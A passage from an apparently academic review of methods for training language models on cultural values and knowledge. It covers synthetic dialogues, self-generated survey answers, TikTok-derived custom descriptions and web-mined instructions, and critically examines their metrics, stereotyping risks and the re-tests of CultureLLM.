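| The same, checked and thinned by clustering | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

The Chinese model gained the most, although it had the fewest seeds, and the Portuguese model gained almost nothing. The Chinese model took only two tests after training, scoring 0.854 on spam and 0.530 on social bias. Its high average therefore comes largely from the spam test, which has little to do with Chinese values.

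To test whether the conversations themselves helped, the researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to list ten reasons for each survey answer, and trained models on those lists. In Chinese, Korean and Turkish, the models trained on conversations did better than those trained on either model's lists, which is good evidence that the dialogue format helps on these tests. But nobody trained the Chinese model on Abdul's opinions, so the gains could still come from practice in giving definite answers, as with CultureLLM.

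The second test used Hofstede's questionnaire, which is more relevant because it asks about values. Each of its six scores comes from the average answers to four questions. The score for power distance, or acceptance of hierarchy, is

35(*m*₇ − *m*₂) + 25(*m*₂₀ − *m*₂₃) + *C*,

where *m*₇ is the average answer to question 7, and so on, and *C* is a constant that researchers choose to bring the scores into a range from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues measured the distance between a model and a culture as the square root of the summed squared differences on the six scores. In their chart, the fine-tuned models are closer to the cultures than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are. They explain their choice of constants only by calling them "proper". A different *C* would move every model's score up or down, and this could change which model is closest.

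In the third test, 24 people aged 22 to 25 learned about a culture by chatting with a model. Half of them used the CulturePark models and half used GPT-4, with two learners per model for each of six cultures. They then answered Hofstede's questionnaire as an exam, and the researchers measured how far their answers were from the culture's real scores. The average distance was 175.75 for CulturePark's learners and 215.59 for GPT-4's. CulturePark's learners were also more satisfied, with a score of 4.33 out of 5 compared with 3 for GPT-4's.

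But both groups did badly. If a culture's six scores lie between 0 and 100, a guess of 50 on all six is at most √(6 × 50²), or about 122, away from them. Only the learners of Arabic culture, and the learners of Spanish culture who used CulturePark, came closer than that. The learners also followed an outline that covered subjects in the exam, such as whether people hesitate to disagree with their boss and whether having two bosses is a bad thing. A model could therefore help them just by taking a clear position on those subjects.

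Many learners complained that GPT-4 was vague and neutral, while the CulturePark models gave straightforward opinions. Li and colleagues count this as a strength of their models, but a culture's members may disagree with each other, which is also a problem for CultureLLM's test with longer answers.

### Training a model on its own beliefs about cultures

CulturePark needs survey answers, which do not exist for every culture or topic. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024) trained a model without them. Their method, CultureSPA, is based on the assumption that the model has already learned a good deal about cultures and needs training to use what it has learned.

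The researchers started with 260 questions from the World Values Survey and had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 write about 13,000 more. The model then answered every question 19 times, first as a real person with its own values and then as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept a country's answer only if it differed from the answer the model gave without a country. For example, if Llama 3 chose "Agree" without a country and "Strongly agree" as a Kenyan, the second answer went into the Kenyan data.

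This left 62,127 examples, about 27% of the possible total. Changed answers were most common for Asian and African countries and for questions about religion, security, corruption and the economy. They were rare for the United States.

Xu and colleagues scored the fine-tuned model by how close its answers were to each country's most common survey answers, where 100 is a perfect match. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 66.22 to 67.29. The original model scored slightly higher, at 67.50, without any training when the researchers told it to think first about which cultures the country resembles and which it differs from. Training on answers produced with that prompt raised the score to 68.01. The gains were uneven across countries, with Kenya's score rising by 2.6 points and Ethiopia's falling by 1.5.

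The selection rule could encourage stereotyping. It removes every question that the model answers the same way when playing a Kenyan as it does by default, so the Kenyan data contains only supposed differences. Xu and colleagues argue that the changed answers are more likely to be accurate, because answers that stay the same whatever the country probably reflect the model's bias.

They tested this by training on equal amounts of unchanged answers, changed answers, or a random mix. Unchanged answers improved the match for countries such as Canada and Britain but clearly worsened it for Asia and Africa. The random mix improved it across countries, and changed answers alone gave the best results. This supports the rule as a way to raise the score, and it suggests that Llama 3's portrayals of these countries were often accurate.

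Xu and colleagues' results do not rule out that the model exaggerates differences between cultures. The researchers also compared how similar the countries' answers were to one another in the model and in the survey, and found that training brought the two patterns closer together. But they measured this with a correlation, which stays the same if every difference between countries grows in proportion. A model could group the countries correctly and still overstate the differences between the groups.

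### Learning from simulated social life

People learn much of their culture by watching and copying others rather than by hearing opinions. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) built on this idea in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*. They had a large model, Llama 3.1 70B, play both people in everyday scenes set in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico or the United Kingdom. Each character had a name, an age, a job and a private goal. In one scene, a security guard in a shopping mall helps a tourist find the toilets.

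The prompts also described each country's culture in phrases based on Hofstede's scores and the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as "highly hierarchical, moderately collective" and "highly restrained" for China. GPT-4 then judged whether each conversation was well written and whether it fitted the culture, and reviewed its own judgements. The researchers discarded conversations that it confidently rated as bad, which left 509 across the five countries.

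Next, a model wrote down the intention behind each line of dialogue and, where relevant, the cultural expectation behind it. Smaller models learned to continue the conversations and explain the intentions.

The explanations sometimes attribute ordinary behaviour to culture. When the guard offers to walk the tourist to the toilets, the label describes this as a sign of respect, customary in China, especially towards an older person, although the guard is 35 and the tourist only 45. The model also cited culture in 53% of the Mexican intentions and 45% of the Chinese ones, but only 30% of the British ones. This gap may reflect real differences between the scenes, or the model may have treated British behaviour as the norm, which needs no explanation.

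To test the trained models, the researchers gave them persona prompts based on 1,000 real survey respondents per country and asked 44 questions about social values. They compared the resulting response distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P*ₖ log(*P*ₖ / *Q*ₖ),

where *P*ₖ is the share of the model's answers on option *k* and *Q*ₖ is the share of real answers. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 0.601 to 0.511, and the share of individual answers that it predicted correctly rose from 32% to 40%. Five other models improved by less. Qwen2.5 7B got slightly worse, from 0.482 to 0.488, but even so it remained closer to the survey than any of the other trained models.

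Liu and colleagues also ran a control that CultureLLM and CulturePark lack. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, on conversations about facts from Wikipedia, and on role-played chats about topics such as local dishes and festivals. None of these reduced the divergence below 0.58. The improvement therefore depends on something in the social conversations, though they did not test whether German conversations would have improved the Chinese results just as much.

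The researchers acknowledge that such conversations may contain stereotypes and caricatures. In a small check, two people from each country rated the intentions in five conversations. These raters accepted 92% of the explicitly cultural explanations for Japan but only 61% for Germany. When evaluators rated whole conversations, they sometimes disagreed completely. One called a conversation an excellent example of the culture, while another called the same conversation impossible.

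### Whose view does Abdul give?

Abdul is a character with an Arab name and background, played by GPT-3.5. Li and colleagues found that his opinions contradicted those of Arab survey respondents when the prompt didn't include the survey answer. For example, the answer for Arabic culture in their data is "strongly agree" for the statement that children suffer when a mother works for pay, but Abdul did not strongly agree without that answer in the prompt. The model apparently kept its default opinion despite the name and background it was given.

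The prompt includes the survey answer, and Abdul must agree with it. If he later expresses doubts, GPT-4 rewrites or removes them. His views then match the recorded answer, but no one speaks for real Arabs who think that children do fine when their mothers work. Abdul may have resembled those people more before GPT-4 corrected him.

CulturePark's data looks like what Adilazuarda and colleagues call a thick description, but a separate problem is that a model supplied the characters' reasons, not the people described. When Abdul defends making his parents proud, he appeals to "filial piety", a term that English writers mostly use for Confucian societies. Many Arabs do feel a strong duty to their parents, but GPT-3.5 may be basing Abdul on a general idea of a non-Western family rather than a specifically Arab one.

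The extracted sentences also turn one character's remarks into claims about everyone in a culture. In another, "the Arabian" emphasises *sabr*, or patience, which includes keeping faith in hard times. *Sabr* is an important idea in Islam, but the sentence also covers Christians and non-religious people in the Middle East. A program produced it from a conversation that no Arab took part in.

### Imitations by outsiders

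People seldom state their own identity as they write, so when a text mentions that someone is blind or Black or Arab, the writer is often somebody else. A model that learns from such text may learn how outsiders talk about a group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, with 3,200 participants in the United States and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They collected answers from members of each group, from outsiders imitating members, and from four models told to speak from the group's perspective.

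On the question of what it is like to have a given identity in America, six measures applied to each of the four models gave 24 comparisons. Answers written as a White person were closer to outsiders' imitations than to White people's own answers in 23 of them, compared with 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border, which has little to do with anyone's opinion on immigration. The pattern did not hold for every group, and it disappeared when the task was to judge whether a comment was toxic, because identity made little difference to those answers. Content moderation tests like CulturePark's are therefore a poor way to detect whether a model misportrays a group.

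Wang and colleagues also found that the models' answers varied less than people's on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve this, because GPT-4 produced nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

The researchers blame training that rewards the most likely text, though the calculation for CultureLLM showed that such training can also preserve variety. Later training to make the models helpful and inoffensive may also contribute, as Wang and colleagues suggest for the GPT models.

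The experiment dates from 2023 and concerns American social groups, so it can't show how today's models portray Koreans or Turks. But it is quite relevant to CulturePark's dialogues, which GPT-3.5 wrote. CulturePark's use of names in its prompts may help. In the experiment, prompts with a typical name for Black men and women, such as Darnell Pierre, usually produced answers closer to the group's own than prompts with the label "Black man" or "Black woman". But CulturePark's prompts also state the culture, so any benefit is uncertain.

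### Caricature in simulated speakers

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) introduced an early way to measure caricature. It defines a simulated speaker as a caricature if the text both sets the speaker apart from others and exaggerates the features that do so. The method scores each text between 0 and 1. A score of 0 means the text resembles what an unspecified "person" writes on the topic, and 1 means it resembles what the persona writes when given no topic. A non-binary character who answers a question about computers by discussing LGBTQ+ activism would score close to 1.

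GPT-4's Middle Eastern, Hispanic, non-binary and conservative personas were among the most exaggerated, in both forum posts and interviews. Broad topics, such as health, produced more caricature than specific ones, such as overcoming a fear of driving. CulturePark uses broad questions about goals in life, then follow-up questions about the speaker's culture, which would tend to encourage caricature. But a persona can score low on caricature and still be stereotyped, as when simulated women praised their new vacuum cleaners.

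Later tests have found similar problems. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models still often stereotyped non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas, and that they equated Middle Eastern identity with being religious. The wording of the prompt also made a significant difference. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) assigned 110 nationalities to four models and asked what emotion a person would feel in situations such as a fight with their parents. The models overgeneralised cultural norms, and their answers differed from people's, especially for negative emotions such as anger.

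Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026) test national differences most directly, in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*. They had four models simulate 300 people per country, using six World Values Survey questions for six countries and a personality test for three. For each question, they averaged the countries' response distributions and measured how far each country was from that average. They then divided the result by the same figure for real respondents, so 100% means the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones do.

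When the prompt stated only where a person was born and lived, the models made countries look roughly two to five times as different as they are (184% to 501% of the real differences). When the prompt contained a long personal profile, the figure fell to between 14% and 59%. The second result is partly due to the study's design, because the researchers drew the profiles from the same pool of traits for every country. Abdul's prompt is closer to the first kind, since it gives his culture, name and gender but no personal profile.

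The first result may also combine two errors, because the figure can rise both when a model understates variation within a culture and when it exaggerates differences between cultures. For example, if every simulated person in one country answers 3 and every one in another answers 4, the measure counts the two countries as completely different, although 3 and 4 are neighbouring options. The measure also ignores the direction of the difference, so a model could score 100% with two countries' answers swapped.

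### What the survey answers can check

CulturePark relies on its seeds and verification step to keep the speakers accurate, and these offer some protection. No pair should teach a model that Arabs hold the opposite of the view recorded in the survey, and checking opinions against the survey raised the moderation scores by 0.010 to 0.042 in the four cultures reported. CultureSPA has no such check, because its answers come only from the model itself. Liu and colleagues used national scores to steer their speakers, but had GPT-4 judge whether a conversation seemed Chinese or Mexican enough.

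However, GPT-4 can only check a character's position against the survey, not his reasons for it. Suppose Abdul says in one dialogue that children suffer when their mothers work because a woman's place is at home, and in another that they suffer because the local nurseries are bad. Both fit the survey answer "strongly agree", so GPT-4 would keep both, and a model would learn them as equally typical. The first reason is a familiar stereotype of Arab men, while the second is a complaint that parents make in many countries. The surveys did not ask respondents for their reasons, so neither GPT-4 nor the researchers could tell which was more common.

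## How is cultural training data gathered from the web and from people?

Surveys rarely ask people about their reasons or the small habits of daily life, but people write about both online. For *CultureBank*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) used a chain of language models to condense 720,000 TikTok comments into about 12,000 descriptions of what people in 730 cultural groups do. They objected to earlier collections that present customs as if everyone in a country followed them, so they gave each description an agreement value between 0 and 1, the share of commenters who agreed with it. CultureLLM and CulturePark have no such measure, so CultureBank could be used to test whether information about disagreement can be kept through to a model's training.

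### From a traveller's tip to a custom

The comments are in English and belong to 34,000 posts from May 2019 to August 2023. In one example from the published version of Shi and colleagues' paper, a traveller in Japan left a tip as thanks, but the owner returned it. A small classifier first decides whether each comment relates to culture. To train it, three student researchers labelled 280 comments, keeping anything even slightly relevant, such as "we also do the same", and rejecting remarks like "cool post".

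Llama 2 70B then fills in a form with eleven fields. In the tipping example, the group is Japan, the actors are customers, the recipients are service staff and the behaviour is trying to tip. The agreement field is 1 if the comment treats the behaviour as normal and 0 if it does not. The owner returned the tip, so this field is 0.

Many commenters describe the same custom in different words, so a program converts the completed forms into embeddings and groups the similar ones. "Japanese people give tips" and "Japanese people do not give tips" could end up in separate groups, which would hide the disagreement. An optional step can prevent this by rewriting negative statements as positive ones and reversing their scores. The program then drops any group with fewer than five comments, since one or two may reflect only personal experience.

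Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, summarises each remaining group as one description. The agreement value is the average score of the *n* comments in the group,

*a* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *n*,

rounded to one decimal place. If eight of ten comments treat a behaviour as normal, *a* is 0.8. Finally, automatic filters and human reviewers remove toxic or otherwise unsuitable descriptions.

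| Stage | What remains | Result of a human check |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting comments | 720,000 comments | none |
| Filtering for relevance | 400,000 comments | 79% of decisions correct |
| Filling in the forms | 400,000 comments | 82% of fields correct |
| Grouping | 13,000 groups | 93% match with one researcher's grouping |
| Summarising | 13,000 descriptions | 89.7% rated faithful to the comments |
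| Removing unsuitable content | 11,754 descriptions | 84.5% rated meaningful |

These figures are decent for such messy material. The researchers also searched the web for support for a sample of the descriptions and found it for 93.3%. They call this "traceability" and do not claim that it shows the descriptions are true, because the annotators often came from other cultures and could not judge that. A widespread stereotype would easily pass this check because many people repeat it online.

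### What the agreement value measures

Most of the groups are small, and 924 of the 1,169 descriptions that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing came from groups of 20 comments or fewer. If 60% of a population considered a behaviour normal and the researchers asked five people at random, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) would be √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5), or about 0.22. Values of 0.4 and 0.8 would both be unsurprising. TikTok commenters aren't a random sample, so the value is even less certain.

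It is also unclear whose agreement the value measures, because the form has a field for the group a comment describes but none for the commenter's own group. The person who left the tip was a visitor, but their comment counts towards the description of Japan as much as a Japanese waiter's would. An agreement value of 1.0 could mean that everyone in a country accepts a custom or that five tourists noticed it.

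The agreement value does reach the model, but only in words. Before training, GPT-3.5 rewrites each description as a paragraph of up to 150 words, with instructions to express the value in phrases such as "around two thirds of the sampled population agrees that", avoid exact figures, and not overgeneralise from a small sample. The paragraph on Iceland, for example, describes leaving babies outside to nap as "widely regarded as a normative practice within the sampled population".

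The paragraph on tipping in Japan shows how this can go wrong. It begins with the claim that in restaurants "it is customary for customers to attempt to tip service staff", although tipping is considered rude or unnecessary in Japanese culture. These customers are probably foreign visitors, and the paragraph presents their mistake as a Japanese custom. It then calls the practice "highly controversial among the sampled population", which suggests that Japanese people are divided about tipping.

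The likely cause is the researchers' prompt, which offers GPT-3.5 both "is considered an unusual behavior" and "is highly controversial" as ways to describe a low value. GPT-3.5 chose controversy, although a low value means most commenters agree that the behaviour is not normal. For answers scored 0 or 1, a simple measure of disagreement is the variance, *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when commenters split evenly but only 0.09 when *a* is 0.1 and nine in ten agree.

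The researchers had already removed some of the disagreement by telling Mixtral to include only the dominant opinion when the comments in a group conflicted. A model trained on this data can learn that some people disagree with a description, but not what they do or think instead.

More can be lost in the second stage of training, which teaches the model to answer users' questions. Shi and colleagues chose 2,000 questions that the model had answered badly and generated better answers by supplying the relevant description. In the prompt, they requested advice that used the description "implicitly" and did not reveal its source, but they did not request any mention of how many people agreed. An answer could therefore follow the instructions with or without a qualifier such as "some people".

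### Small gains from training

The researchers tested the trained models with questions based on the held-out descriptions. GPT-4 then estimated the probability that each answer implied the description. The entailment score is the average of these probabilities, out of 100. Fine-tuning raised Mixtral's score from 66.9 to 67.5. A version that used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour better answers over worse ones, reached 68.7. People judged this version more culturally aware than the original Mixtral in 36% of comparisons, equally good in 49%, and less culturally aware in 15%.

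These improvements were modest and came from the less familiar customs. The DPO version's score rose from 66.3 to 68.1 on descriptions backed by 20 or fewer comments. It fell from 73.9 to 72.4 on those backed by more than 50, but there were only 70 such descriptions. The human judges found the comparison difficult, partly because they did not belong to the cultures concerned.

The entailment score also ignores the agreement value. A model scores as well for repeating a description that one in ten commenters accepted as for repeating one that all of them accepted. A careful answer that customs vary might even score lower.

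Success on this test did not always carry over to others. In CultureNLI, Americans and Indians labelled pairs of statements by whether one follows from the other. The original Mixtral scored 59.9 on the Americans' labels and 60.8 on the Indians', while the DPO version scored 56.3 and 55.4. The version without DPO scored slightly higher than the original on both. On international survey questions, both versions came closer to people's answers than the original did.

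### What people post about culture shock

All the TikTok comments came from posts with the hashtags #culturaldifference and #cultureshock. Few people would use either hashtag to post about something cultures share, such as parents worrying about their children's exams. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to post when something has surprised them, and that the data may therefore overstate differences and reinforce stereotypes.

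Suppose two countries share 90 of 100 everyday habits and differ in the other ten. The hashtags would mostly collect comments about those ten. A model that learned about the countries only from these comments would portray the two countries as having almost nothing in common, even if every comment were true and every agreement value accurate. Better fact-checking therefore cannot prevent this kind of between-culture exaggeration.

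The extraction step adds to the effect because the researchers told Llama 2 to look for traits "not typically seen in other cultures" and to ignore behaviour common to several. The relevance classifier deliberately keeps comments like "we also do the same", which are the best evidence in the collection that two cultures are alike, but these are the comments most likely to be removed during extraction.

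Many descriptions are about visitors' reactions. In one, which has an agreement value of 0.9, Americans in France "experience culture shock, express surprise, and feel confused". The questions that Shi and colleagues generated for training are often written from a visitor's point of view too. The person asking about tips in Japan is an American planning a first trip, and another question, which Sahu and colleagues reproduce, comes from a shy traveller who has heard that Americans are very friendly. Such questions train a model to explain a culture to outsiders. That is useful for travel advice, but the 81 people whom Sahu and colleagues surveyed in several countries most wanted cultural awareness for creative writing, translation, and emails and messages.

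The collection contains details that a survey would never cover. According to one description, Norwegians let children eat sweets only on Saturdays, with an agreement value of 0.8. According to another, Californians complain about the cost of living but prefer to stay. The collection also includes groups such as Italian Americans, where a survey would usually record only a nationality.

However, the concerns that appear typical of a culture depend on the website. With the same method, "community and identity" made up 19% of the descriptions from Reddit and 5% of those from TikTok, while "social norms and etiquette" made up 6% on Reddit and 13% on TikTok. On both sites, religious practices made up about 1% or less, and family dynamics about 2%. Religion and family are central subjects of the World Values Survey, so a model trained on CultureBank would learn about largely different parts of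 life than one trained on survey answers.

### Turning ordinary web pages into instructions

Later researchers used general web text, so they did not depend on posts about culture shock. In *CRAFT*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) searched an English collection for passages about Singapore, the Philippines and the United States. They wrote at least 150 keywords per country and kept passages that contained two or more. The Singaporean list includes tourist sights such as the Merlion statue, but also HDB flats, the public housing where many residents live. A language model then wrote a question about each passage and answered it with access to the passage.

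The researchers mixed 20,000 of these pairs with 50,000 general instructions and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They tested every version on multiple-choice questions about all three countries, which shows how much of the gain depends on training with data about the country in the questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Cultural data added | Singapore test | Philippines test | US test |
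|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 46.4 | 65.5 |
| Singapore | 68.3 | 46.2 | 65.2 |
| Philippines | 64.3 | 49.2 | 65.4 |
| United States | 65.3 | 48.4 | 67.1 |

Models scored highest on each country's test when trained on that country's data, so they learned something specific to the country. But American data alone raised the Singapore score by 2.7 points, nearly half of the 5.7-point gain from Singaporean data. On the Philippines test, American data raised the score by 2.0 points, compared with 2.8 for Philippine data. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from practice with this kind of question rather than from knowledge of the country.

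The web passages mattered too. When ChatGPT-3.5 answered the same questions without seeing them, training on its answers raised the Singapore score only to 64.2 and lowered the other two countries' scores below the starting point. A different model, Zephyr, wrote the answers that used the passages, so the passages may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that answers based on text about a country make better training data than answers a model generates without it.

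Keyword searches also introduce errors. One of the published Singaporean examples asks about Kuala Lumpur, which is in Malaysia. Another is about the refurbishment of a hotel on Orchard Road; text that mentions a place often comes from people selling something there.

Pham, Li and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *CultureInstruct*. They began with 2.5 billion documents, reduced them to 12 million by keyword, and then kept the 214,000 that most resembled examples from ten existing cultural datasets. A model tuned to write instructions turned these into 1.5 million exercises, such as multiple-choice questions and summaries. Removing near-duplicates and test questions left 430,000 exercises on 183 countries. Training Qwen2 72B on them, together with several older datasets, raised its score on CulturalBench, a difficult test of cultural knowledge, from 65.1% to 74.0%.

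Scores also rose on another test, CANDLE, but this is weaker evidence because the older datasets in the mix included CANDLE's own training set.

Many of the exercises have answers that can be checked against the source document, so stereotyping is less of a danger than with opinions, but variation can still get lost. One document describes Vietnamese cuisine as extremely diverse and divides it into northern, central and southern styles. From this, the model wrote a question about the characteristic flavours of Vietnamese cuisine and answered it with a single list for the whole country. The answer doesn't contradict the document, but it leaves out the regional differences.

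The dataset also contains little about everyday life. Religion and history are its largest topics, while "social life" makes up just 4.35%. Pham and colleagues explain that such material is hard to find and filter in general web text. To compensate, they added CultureBank to the training mix. This carries the selection effects of CultureBank's two TikTok hashtags into models whose developers did not search for posts about culture shock themselves.

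### Critiques of a model's own answers

The methods described so far teach every model the same material, including things it already knows. In *CulFiT*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2025) tried to focus on what a particular model gets wrong. They took their facts from CultureBank and two other collections, and prepared the training data as follows.

1. A generating model combines related facts into a paragraph and writes a question that the paragraph can answer.
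2. The same model writes a reference answer from the paragraph, and the model to be trained answers from memory.
3. The generating model breaks both answers into single claims and compares them. It notes each reference claim that the trained model left out or contradicted.
4. It combines these notes into a critique and translates the example into a language relevant to the culture, then back into English to check that the meaning has survived.

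During fine-tuning, the model sees the question, its own answer and the critique, and learns to produce the reference answer. A later stage uses DPO on cases where the model's answer differed substantially from the reference. Feng and colleagues measure the difference with an F1 score, as in the CultureLLM tests, but count claims instead of texts. With *P* (precision) as the share of the model's claims that match the reference, and *R* (recall) as the share of the reference's claims that the model covered,

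F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If an answer makes five claims and four of them match a reference of eight claims, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. The researchers used only answers that scored below 0.7 for DPO.

On a test of open-ended questions, the method raised the average F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 64.5 to 72.9 out of 100. Training without the critiques raised it only to 68.6, so the critiques account for about half of the gain. The researchers built this test with the same method as the training data, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with the style of the reference answers. But the model also improved on CulturalBench, from 66.5% to 73.1%.

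Whether the method reduces or spreads stereotypes depends on the reference answers. Feng and colleagues describe their source collections as mostly separate, assertive statements. If a collection states that people in a country do something and the model replies that it varies by region, the comparison could count the more careful answer as a contradiction and train the model not to give it. But some reference answers do describe variation. One explains how rules on the hijab differ between Gaza, Iran, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and how Iran went from banning veils in 1936 to requiring Islamic dress after the 1979 revolution.

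### Subjects that languages do not share

*C-Mining* finds seeds with a multilingual embedding model instead of asking a person or a language model what counts as cultural. The embedding model places texts with similar meanings near one another, even when they are in different languages. Articles about mathematics in English, Chinese and German should end up close together. An article about *jianghu*, a Chinese term for a social world with its own moral code, has no close counterpart in other languages, so it should sit among other Chinese texts.

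The method starts with Wikipedia articles in several languages. A program discards entries for things like dates and measurements, then keeps articles that are typical of their subject and whose paragraphs hang together. It pools the remaining articles from all languages and sorts them into groups by their embeddings. For each group *G* and language *l*, it computes

γ = (number of articles in *G* written in *l*) / (number of articles in *G*).

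The method kept groups of at least five articles in which more than 80% were in one language, such as nine in Chinese and one in German. A large Qwen model then used each group's central terms to write the 50,000 training pairs.

Fine-tuning on these pairs raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on the hard version of CulturalBench from 34.75% to 40.78%. A control experiment with a larger model supports the choice of seeds. Qwen3 32B scored 44.62% before training and 46.98% after training on data written from the mined seeds. When the same writing process used random Wikipedia articles instead, the score fell slightly below where it started, to 43.31%.

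This method selects for contrast even more strictly than the TikTok hashtags do, because a subject qualifies only if other languages lack it. That excludes anything Chinese and German speakers have in common. Translators rated the seeds highly for cultural specificity, but that rating measures how distinctive a term is, not how much it matters to people. *Jianghu* is distinctively Chinese, but most Chinese people presumably spend more of their day on work, meals and family, as Germans do.

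This method also uses language as a proxy for culture, with the same weaknesses as elsewhere. An article may lack counterparts in other languages because nobody has translated it, which reflects what Wikipedia's volunteers have worked on more than it reflects culture.

### Data that people write or rate

Another way to gather cultural data is to ask people from the cultures concerned. Contributors to the Aya dataset wrote their own instructions, and participants in PRISM talked to language models and rated the replies. Sahu and colleagues counted only prompts, not answers, and found a larger share of cultural prompts in both datasets than in more ordinary ones.

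| Dataset | Where the prompts come from | Share of prompts tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Aya | contributors in a multilingual community | 68% |
| PRISM | participants' conversations with models | 50% |
| ShareLM | conversations that users chose to share | 24% |
| UltraFeedback | user prompts, with replies rated by AI | 18% |
| Dolci Instruct | existing and new instruction sets, partly synthetic | 12% |

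These percentages are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the tagging model's agreement with the majority of human annotators was 0.61 for Hindi, 0.27 for English and 0.11 for traditional Chinese. Still, the difference between Aya and Dolci is too large to be explained by tagging errors. Programming exercises don't explain Dolci's low figure either, because the researchers excluded code from its sample.

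The content differs in kind as well as quantity. In one PRISM conversation, a British participant writes that they hated the vote to leave the European Union and have always felt European. In the 2016 referendum 52% voted to leave, so a dataset with one answer per country would have recorded the opposite view. A first-person remark expresses only the writer's own view, so a dataset can include it without presenting it as a statement about the British.

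*CARE* (2025) is more targeted, collecting native speakers' preferences between answers to questions about Arab, Chinese and Japanese culture. It criticises PRISM for using generic English questions. Sahu and colleagues classed half of PRISM's prompts as cultural, but they used a different standard. They count a remark about Brexit as cultural because it expresses a political attitude, whereas *CARE* calls for questions that depend on knowledge of a particular culture and are written in that culture's language.

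Datasets curated by native speakers are small, partly because human work is expensive. *CARE* lists between 190 and 262 culture-specific questions for each of the three cultures, while CultureInstruct has 430,000 exercises. *C-Mining* estimates that finding cultural seeds among a million texts would cost at least $50,000 with human reviewers at five cents a text, about $1,750 with a commercial language model, and about $11 with its mining method.

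These figures somewhat favour automation because they cover only the search for seeds, not the large model that *C-Mining* then needs to write the training pairs. Also, no one would have people read a million texts to compile a few hundred good questions. However, five cents would not pay a native speaker to write a question and carefully compare several answers, so each finished item costs much more than the estimate suggests.

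It takes less work to select cultural examples from general instruction data that people and models have already written. Sahu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the 15% of examples tagged as cultural in a multilingual version of Dolci. Its score rose by 0.2 points on a test of social norms, but fell by 0.8 on everyday cultural knowledge and by 5.0 on mathematics. They suggest that data created for the purpose may work better. Keeping all the data and adding labels for culture, place and subject was more successful, raising the social norms score by 8 points over training on the same data without labels.

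Data gathered from people can still stereotype a culture. Volunteers can repeat stereotypes of their own country, and those who join an online project may be younger or better educated than their neighbours. Ratings can also hide disagreement within a culture, because preference training normally needs a winner for each pair of answers. If seven Japanese raters prefer one answer and three prefer the other, a dataset that stores only the winner records the majority's preference as Japan's. Researchers can avoid this by using a training method that preserves the split.

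## Do higher scores show that a model has learned a culture?

CultureLLM's models moderated content better than GPT-3.5, but the original experiments could not show whether the gain came from the cultures' answers or only from practice in picking an option. Other researchers have since trained newer models on the same data, and their results suggest that much of the gain had little to do with culture.

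The tests also address different aims. Content moderation tests judgement, CulturalBench tests knowledge, and comparisons with surveys test opinion. A good result on one kind of test is weak evidence that a model would do well on the other two.

### CultureLLM's data in newer models

*From Surveys to Narratives* describes the largest re-test. The researchers trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures, the original nine plus Greek, and tested them on the same 59 moderation datasets. The table gives the average F1 score out of 100 and the share of invalid answers, with a range where the paper reports two figures.

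| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Invalid before | Invalid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 23.8 | 27.2 | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.0 | 28.0 | 21% | 11% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 40.4 | 39.2 | 12–13% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 49.1 | 48.5 | 7–9% | 0% |

Only the base model, which had not been trained as an assistant, improved. The three instruction-tuned models did slightly worse. More than half of Llama's drop came from the Spanish tests, where its score fell from 39.1 to 25.9.

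An invalid answer is one that fails to choose an option. For example, one model was asked whether a German tweet insulting the Social Democrats was offensive, and it only repeated the question. Training reduced invalid answers in every model, which could account for most of the base model's gain. Its share of invalid answers fell by 5.4 percentage points. If half of the newly valid answers were right, they would add about 2.7 points of accuracy. That is close to the model's 3.4-point gain in F1, although accuracy and F1 are different measures. The instruction-tuned models also gave more valid answers but scored lower, so their valid answers were probably less accurate than before.

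The choice of model mattered far more than the training. Qwen without any cultural data scored almost 20 points higher than instruction-tuned Llama.

CultureLLM did better in a second re-test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, trained the same instruction-tuned Llama on the data for five cultures and used two moderation tests for each. The average score rose in four of the five, including from 31.0 to 49.7 in Arabic and from 44.1 to 58.5 in Turkish, and fell slightly in Bengali. The two studies used different prompts, and this one used only ten tests, compared with 59 in the other. Some scores also varied widely between training runs. On the Chinese test for gender bias, five runs averaged 17 with a standard deviation of 12.

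Even here, training did no better than a good prompt. Zhang and colleagues also gave Llama, without the cultural training, instructions explaining some ideas from anthropology, such as the difference between insiders' and outsiders' views of a culture. The prompted model averaged 48.7 across the five cultures, compared with 47.9 for the model trained on each culture's answers and 40.3 for the model with neither the training nor the instructions. In a partial repeat with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, training on CultureLLM's data lowered the Arabic average from 65.1 to 62.8 and raised the Bengali average from 33.0 to 41.5.

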